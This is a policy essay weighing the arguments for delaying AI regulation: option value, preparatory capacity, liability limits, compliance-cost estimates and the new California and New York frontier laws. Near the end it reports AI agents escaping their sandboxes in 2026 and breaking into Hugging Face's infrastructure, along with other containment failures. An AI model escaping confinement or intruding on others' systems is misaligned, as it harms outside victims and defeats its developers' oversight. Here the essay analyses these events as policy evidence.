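A legislature that first learns whether the danger is real will pass the rule only if it is needed. But a real danger will meanwhile have done some harm, d, which the rule comes too late to prevent. Waiting therefore yields

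½ × (30 − d − 10) = 10 − d/2.

Waiting is better only if d is below 10, that is, if less than a third of the harm happens before the legislature acts.

So far the example treats both the law and the harm as permanent. Suppose instead that a legislature can repeal the rule if the danger proves imaginary, and recover a share r of its cost. Acting now then yields 5 + 5r, and waiting is better only if

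d < 10 × (1 − r).

If the legislature can recover half the cost, the limit on d falls to 5. If it can recover all of it, waiting is never better. By the same logic, d should include only harm that nobody can repair or compensate for. The result depends on whether the law or the harm is harder to undo.

This at least partly favors Rinehart on the Texas and Virginia bills. People who lose a job or a loan because of a biased program can sue, and legislatures seldom repeal a regulatory scheme once companies and officials have organized themselves around it. With extinction, the whole harm of 30 may come at once. Waiting then yields nothing, because no harm is left for a rule to prevent, while acting now still yields 5. Effective altruists have accordingly used option value for the opposite purpose. According to *Option value an introductory guide*, a post on their forum, it has served as an argument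 for reducing existential risk.

In 2024, Rinehart wanted anyone who delays a technology to count what people lose in the meantime. When a legislature delays a law, that loss is d, which he does not consider separately in his 2025 articles. He answers critics who think the risks are too high to wait by saying that "robust regulatory tools" already exist, which in effect assumes that existing law keeps d small.

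The example also assumes that the legislature will learn from waiting whether the danger is real. If it has only a probability q of learning this, and must otherwise decide as ignorant as before, the limit on d becomes 10q. At q = 0, waiting only adds harm. Dean Ball, whom Rinehart also quotes against TRAIGA's paperwork, did learn from waiting. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 because new "reasoning models" had impressed him, as his interviewer Robert Wiblin reports. Ball could learn this from models that had not yet caused a catastrophe. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, however, most supporters of SB 1047 thought it irresponsible to wait for models that could pose the threats they had in mind, though they agreed that current models did not.

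Rinehart touches on this problem in *The Value of Waiting*, where he writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention" and that the federal government should deal with speculative risks. He does not explain how anyone would detect them. Officials would need access to new models, people able to test them, and some requirement that companies report what they find. Few of the laws he lists provide for that.

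### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) addresses how to acquire that knowledge. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, share much of Rinehart's skepticism. They think governments have been terrible at predicting technology, and cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also agree that regulatory schemes are hard to change once in place. Unlike Rinehart, they want governments to use the waiting period to prepare.

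Their argument has four assumptions:

- Within ten years, developers may build "transformative" AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

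The main objection to simple waiting concerns the fourth assumption. If a government starts to hire experts and set up secure channels for information only when the danger is unmistakable, harm continues while it prepares. In the example, a lack of capacity makes d larger and q smaller. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, faster hiring and better security against theft of model weights. They think these measures would place little burden on companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

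In the example, raising q from one half to certainty adds 2.5 to the value of waiting, so such knowledge is worth up to 2.5 to a legislature that intends to wait. Winter and Bullock go much further and want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital." They reason that even a 5% chance of a useful effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. Their conclusion follows only if the stakes are as large as their first assumption implies, and they say defending that assumption is beyond the scope of their essay. A reporting rule costs so little that much smaller stakes would justify it.

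Someone with Rinehart's distrust of agencies might object that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this "a legitimate concern." They answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposals help officials learn about AI without letting them restrict it. They concede that reporting duties could still grow into a burden. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) says he cannot promise that no one will abuse the new powers.

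An option to regulate later also has little value if nobody will use it. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, which makes Rinehart's preference for federal action on speculative risks hard to satisfy. On its website, LawAI (2026) published a proposal by two writers who usually disagree about regulation. They observe that people who want rules may refuse to wait because they do not believe their opponents' implicit promise to regulate later. They propose an "automatability trigger," a law that legislators pass now but that takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a ban on exporting certain dangerous models would begin once a tool could identify those models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 a model. The writers admit that a hostile administration could delay the official finding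 that such a tool exists. They also assume that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous, but only for risks that grow with general capability.

Option value also counts against some ways of stopping regulation. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) gave it qualified support and called the speed of state lawmaking "deeply troubling." The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Winter and Bullock object that banning state laws without a federal law to replace them would have taken away the states' options for years, and that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban. They apply Rinehart's reasoning more consistently than the moratorium's supporters did, because a legislature that holds back can change its mind the following year unless a federal ban prevents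 it.

### The three principles

Rinehart offers state legislators three principles. Legislators should focus on actual harms rather than "theoretical boogeymen." They should use existing legal frameworks, because courts have for centuries adapted the common law, which judges develop case by case, to new technologies. And they should not leave the hard work of legislating to a new agency, whose head might later tighten the rules on everyone.

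Rinehart supports new laws that fill gaps in existing ones. He approvingly quotes the analyst Adam Thierer, who preferred two narrower Virginia bills to House Bill 2094. One would have let the state's consumer office run programs against AI fraud, and the other would have required labels on AI-generated content.

Texas ended up close to his view on agencies. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) allows the new council to study, train and recommend, but bars it from adopting binding rules or guidance.

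However, the third principle fits awkwardly with the argument from options. If flexibility is valuable, an agency that can revise a definition may be better than a statute that only the legislature can amend. Winter and Bullock give SB 1047's $100 million threshold as an example. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, and California would have needed a new bill to respond.

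In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) doubts that agencies are so nimble. He describes how required analyses, reviews and expected lawsuits have slowed American rulemaking so much that agencies often avoid it. That reduces agencies' advantage over legislatures, but it doesn't show that legislatures are faster.

Rinehart supports the second principle with three examples. The Massachusetts attorney general issued an advisory stating that existing consumer protection law applies to AI. The Department of Justice sued Meta over bias in housing advertisements and reached a settlement, which he describes as a win. The Federal Trade Commission settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over what he calls "algorithmic unfairness." Rinehart says the two cases confirmed that anti-discrimination law covers AI systems.

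These are good examples of the claim that AI has no general exemption from the law. They are less useful as precedents than Rinehart suggests, because both cases ended in settlements, which do not bind later courts. They also depend on officials reading their powers broadly. Rinehart says the Massachusetts advisory extends the state's "expansive policing power" to AI, yet in 2024 he criticized the Food and Drug Administration for stretching its authority to cover tobacco. The Cato Institute, which also favors generally applicable law, warns that agencies may interpret their existing rules overzealously and deter useful applications of AI. Relying on existing law may therefore leave officials with a good deal of discretion, even though it limits what legislators do.

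The examples concern discrimination and consumer harm, the subjects of the Texas and Virginia bills. Such cases have identifiable victims and a company that can pay and can change its conduct afterwards, all of which may be missing in a catastrophe.

### Whether existing law can deter a catastrophe

Dickinson gives the most thorough recent defense of general law. He mainly argues that it governs duties and injuries, whatever tool someone uses to cause an injury. For example, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. In Dickinson's account, a court can handle such a case under existing defamation law, even though no human wrote the sentence. It can ask, as usual, whether the company designed the product defectively or kept publishing the falsehood after learning of it.

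He admits that AI creates harder cases. A self-driving car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that is not there, for reasons in its neural network that nobody can trace to a programmer's mistake. Courts can impose strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault. They can apply *res ipsa loquitur*, which presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. Or they can adopt law professor Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to compare the AI's safety record with the average for people and other AI systems doing the same task.

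Dickinson uses elevators as his historical example. Courts applied ordinary negligence law to early elevators, but legislatures soon added detailed statutes, some of them odd, such as Minnesota's requirement for licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He argues that such laws become outdated, that large companies shape them to keep out competitors, and that legislators cannot know enough to write them well. He would let innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes harm.

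Some of the elevator statutes were sensible, though. By Dickinson's own account, some required safety clutches and automatic doors. More importantly, elevator accidents killed few people at a time, so courts could learn from one accident, set a standard of care and apply it to the next. This also works well for defamation and car crashes, but it requires a series of accidents that society can survive.

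It also needs defendants who can pay. Winter and Bullock agree that the threat of lawsuits is one of the main things discouraging AI companies from harming large numbers of people, but doubt that present tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, gives companies the right incentives. One reason for doubt is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. The Hand formula sets the burden of a precaution, B, against the expected loss, P × L. A company with total assets W that cares only about money will instead take a precaution that removes the risk if

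B < P × min(L, W),

where min(L, W) is the smaller of the loss and the company's assets.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and a $20 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 billion, so a court would find the company negligent for omitting the precaution. But the company can lose no more than its $500 billion value, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it saves money by taking the chance. Strict liability does not change this, because it makes the victims' case easier to prove but does not increase the amount the company can pay. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, as the commenter Rinehart quoted in 2024 had acknowledged.

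Companies have other reasons to be careful. For example, their owners and employees would suffer in the same disaster. Rinehart also notes that existing law, besides awarding damages afterwards, lets officials recall products once they know of a defect. However, no recall could retrieve a model whose weights the developer had already published.

Changing liability law can narrow some of its gaps. Bullock points to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who proposes strict liability for certain harms, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. If a small accident came first, punitive damages could make the company pay for the larger disaster it had risked. Insurers could demand precautions before a release, but their capital is limited too. Compulsory insurance would also impose a duty on companies before they harm anyone, which goes against Dickinson's principle. Rinehart could accept it more easily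 as a repair to existing law, but a legislature would have to pass it while the danger was still speculative.

Winter and Bullock's most concrete example concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in 2026 found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. They write that releasing an equally capable model to the public without warning might have caused significant harm but would likely have been legal. Many whistleblower laws protect employees who report a violation of the law, so an employee who wanted to warn the government about such a release might have had no protection. California's SB 53 covers disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only by employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing them.

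## Compliance costs, enacted laws and AI incidents as tests of the argument, 2025 to 2026

A month after he argued for waiting, Rinehart tried to measure what AI legislation would cost. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) compares official cost estimates for three rules with estimates he obtained from language models. These figures can be used to check his claim that policy built on speculative catastrophe imposes serious costs.

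### The cost studies

Two of the rules come from the California Consumer Privacy Act. One requires businesses to assess the risks of how they handle personal data. The other requires them to tell people when software makes significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or loans, and to let them opt out. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed the third. It would have required developers of the most advanced models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days.

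Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each to act as a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the hours of work:

| Hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Privacy risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
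| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

Rinehart concludes that officials probably underestimate the burden systematically. The figures for later years support this better than those for the first year, when ChatGPT's estimates were often below the official number. Nobody compared the estimates with the hours a real company had spent, so it is unclear whether the officials or the models were closer to the truth. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. He also has a separate reason to distrust official figures. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates and found large errors. But the errors went both ways, with one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

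Rinehart then converts the hours into costs over ten years, and here his totals are about ten times too large. California's economists put the cost of the risk assessments at $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. Over ten years that comes to at most

$207 million + 9 × $62 million = $765 million,

and discounting future costs, as he does, makes it smaller. He gives $4.4 billion to $7 billion. For the rule on automated decisions, the official figures add up to at most $3.1 billion, and he gives up to $28.3 billion. The totals he derives from the models' hours are too large by the same factor. For Claude and Grok's estimates of the risk assessments, he reports $47.3 billion to $74.1 billion, when the hours, wages and number of businesses in his study yield roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. The mistake does not affect the hours themselves, or the finding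 that these two models expected several times the official cost.

In September 2025 Rinehart applied the method to a much broader California bill, AB 1018, in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*. The bill would have regulated software that helps make consequential decisions in employment, housing, health care, finance and many other fields. Its definitions were so wide that the State Water Board warned they might cover Excel workbooks. Rinehart used four models this time and estimates that a firm would mostly pay $2 million to $6 million over a decade, with extremes of $620,000 and $8.3 million. These totals also look too high. The largest first-year cost he reports is $132,000, and nine more years at twice that rate would bring the total to only about $2.5 million.

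Rinehart estimates that the bill, which did not pass, would have cost the whole economy "billions to low trillions," even if only 5% of businesses had to comply. When he asked the models which industries it would cover, their lists ranged from 19 kinds of business to 92. He concedes that his cost estimate is sure to exceed the real impact. Public bodies' estimates of their own costs are more convincing. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to pay $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year afterwards.

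### What a frontier developer would pay

Of these measures, only the federal reporting rule, part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, came from concern about what the most capable models might do. The California privacy rules and AB 1018 deal with personal data and decisions about individuals, which legislators could regulate even if they weren't worried about catastrophe.

The reporting rule would have cost a frontier developer very little. The bureau expected 5,000 hours of work a year in total, spread over at most 15 companies, and Rinehart divides by 15 to get 333 hours each. If only about five companies had to report, as Winter and Bullock expected, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate and a good deal more than the occasional email they described. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in California's study, Claude's figure comes to

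1,140 × $100.61 ≈ $115,000,

or about 0.1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Trade associations told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The highest figure Rinehart cites, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, is $815,500 a year, which is still less than 1% of such a run.

He obtained a similar result for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year, which he describes as effectively a full-time employee. At the lawyers' rate, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000. The bill applied to frontier models that cost at least $100 million to train, so a developer would have paid less than 0.3% of the cost of training one model.

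Rinehart's figures are therefore evidence mainly against broad rules on automated decisions, which can reach tens of thousands of businesses. He makes a good case against these rules. A restaurant's scheduling program poses much less risk than software that screens loan applicants, yet AB 1018 would have put both under similar requirements. But these rules address discrimination and privacy, where harm to identifiable people is easiest to demonstrate. He can consistently oppose them, since he would rely on existing law for such harms. His figures do not support the claim that fear of catastrophe produces the costly rules.

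The estimates cover hours of paperwork but leave out the largest cost that a frontier law could impose, which is the value of a model that a developer delays or never releases. A reporting duty causes little delay, but a pause, or a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, could cost far more than any of the estimates.

Rinehart also objects to the RAISE Act for a reason unrelated to compliance costs. He argues that anyone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon is limited mainly by access to dangerous materials, and that training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop someone determined to misuse it. Filters and monitoring outside the model give developers better protection. These points support regulating the materials and not prescribing how developers train their models. They are a weaker reason to oppose requiring developers to publish safety plans,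 because a plan can also describe the filters and monitoring.

### How much law the fear of catastrophe has produced

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They complain that the media call all of these "AI legislation," though the subjects range from deepfakes to rogue AI. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that legislators in 44 states and the District of Columbia had introduced over 800 more by March 20, 2026.

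Few of these bills concern frontier models. Only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier laws when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* appeared in October 2026. Three laws would be about 2% of the AI laws states enacted in 2025, even if all three had passed that year. The share among bills introduced is less certain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank on international security, names five frontier bills as examples, including ones in Michigan and Massachusetts. Even fifty such bills would be only about 4% of the 2025 total. Critics of regulation also object to many other kinds of AI law. Frontier safety laws are one of ten kinds of state AI policy that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers terrible. The others include anti-bias laws, limits on algorithmic pricing and taxes on automation.

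A count of laws understates their importance, however, because a single state can regulate most of the leading developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind them.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047, to address catastrophic risk from AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned that a frontier model might design the next pandemic, or become autonomous and disrupt critical infrastructure. It also recorded critics' objection, much like Rinehart's, that the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that large developers must write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models, and report regularly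 to the state. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and gave developers with revenue below $500 million lighter duties, according to a later analysis by the Assembly committee.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and Davis Polk reports that it follows California's law much more closely than the earlier bill did. Rinehart's estimate of up to 2,810 hours therefore applies to a different text from the one New York adopted.

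| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Rinehart warned state legislators against this kind of power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that only the attorney general can sue under the Act, which gives private citizens no right to do so.

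In the October report, John Bailey, Rinehart's colleague at AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Rinehart started from the same observation about speed but concluded that legislators should wait.

### Whether only Washington should act

In November 2025 Rinehart testified before Congress's Joint Economic Committee. In his written statement, *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization* (2025), he calls the spread of state laws the single biggest risk to AI innovation. He asks Congress to rely first on existing law and to pass a narrow preemption statute, which would override state laws. His best example is Colorado's 2024 AI Act. State officials first said they could carry it out within existing budgets, but the state's budget director later put the cost at $2.5 million to $5 million a year. That law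 addresses algorithmic discrimination, however, and of the state measures whose costs he discusses, only the RAISE Act targets frontier models. The statement does not discuss superintelligence or extinction.

The usual reply is that the states are doing useful work that Congress has left undone. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argue that states can try different rules, compare the results and inform a better federal policy. Rinehart's own argument from option value gives this some support, since a legislature that waits in order to learn can learn from other states' laws.

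But companies may have to comply with fifty different state experiments. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist at the Hoover Institution, calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem" in the institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026) and compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. The problem is real for rules on automated decisions, but so far it is modest for frontier models. California and New York use the same computing threshold, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

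The federal government has mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI without setting frontier rules of its own. Loesel's *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026) recounts that President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order within hours of returning to office. The order behind the reporting rule was therefore already gone when Rinehart estimated the rule's cost. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025) describes as an attempt to block a "patchwork." The order did not repeal those laws, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises developers to comply with both New York's and California's until Congress or the courts intervene.

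The White House followed in March 2026 with a framework for legislation. *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong* (Longe, 2026) lists the framework's seven areas, which include child protection, intellectual property, workforce development and preemption, but not catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's Mythos model then led some officials to reconsider. They proposed that independent testers, under government supervision, verify the safety of new models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that AI models are not drugs. The administration had earlier scrapped a duty to report test results, but it was now considering a much stricter rule because of evidence about a model's abilities, before any disaster had occurred. This is how Rinehart's case for waiting is supposed to work,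 although the government had meanwhile given up one way of getting such evidence.

Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. The one most clearly driven by concern about existential risk is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) calls its measures some of the most radical in American legislative history. The bill fits Rinehart's description of precautionary policy far better than SB 53 does, but it has not become law. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any strict bill would also face a likely veto.

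### Science fiction and the incidents of 2026

Rinehart's doubts about frontier laws rest partly on his judgment about which dangers are real. In May 2024, he quoted Dean Ball's phrase "the stuff of science fiction" and wrote that he tended to agree. Ball was referring to SB 1047's inclusion of hypothetical models that break the law on their own and cause great damage, and of model weights that "escape" from data centers.

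LawAI reports that two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems, and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents.

The Hugging Face breach counts against the first half of Ball's remark because it shows that AI agents can leave the environment their developer confined them to and harm a real victim. It does not show that a model's weights can escape, and breaking into one company's systems is not in itself a critical harm under SB 1047's definition.

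The containment failures are also weak evidence about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues set out a five-step argument for existential risk, and the failures give some support to its first step, the difficulty of specifying what an AI should do, because the agents did not stay within the limits their developers had set. An escape from a sandbox does not establish the later steps, such as rapid self-improvement and successful resistance to correction. People who already accepted those steps have reason to worry more, because developers failed to contain models much weaker than a superintelligence, but the failures give doubters little reason to change their minds.

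The incidents bear more directly on Rinehart's view that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Officials must hear about failures like these to detect a danger, and the new laws may not ensure that they do. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that state laws may be poorly equipped for events like the Hugging Face breach, and also finds important limits in the European Union's reporting duty. California's legislators had narrowed some of SB 53's categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. That change fits Rinehart's preference for demonstrated harms, but it means that a developer may not have to report a near miss, which is the most useful warning of a disaster.
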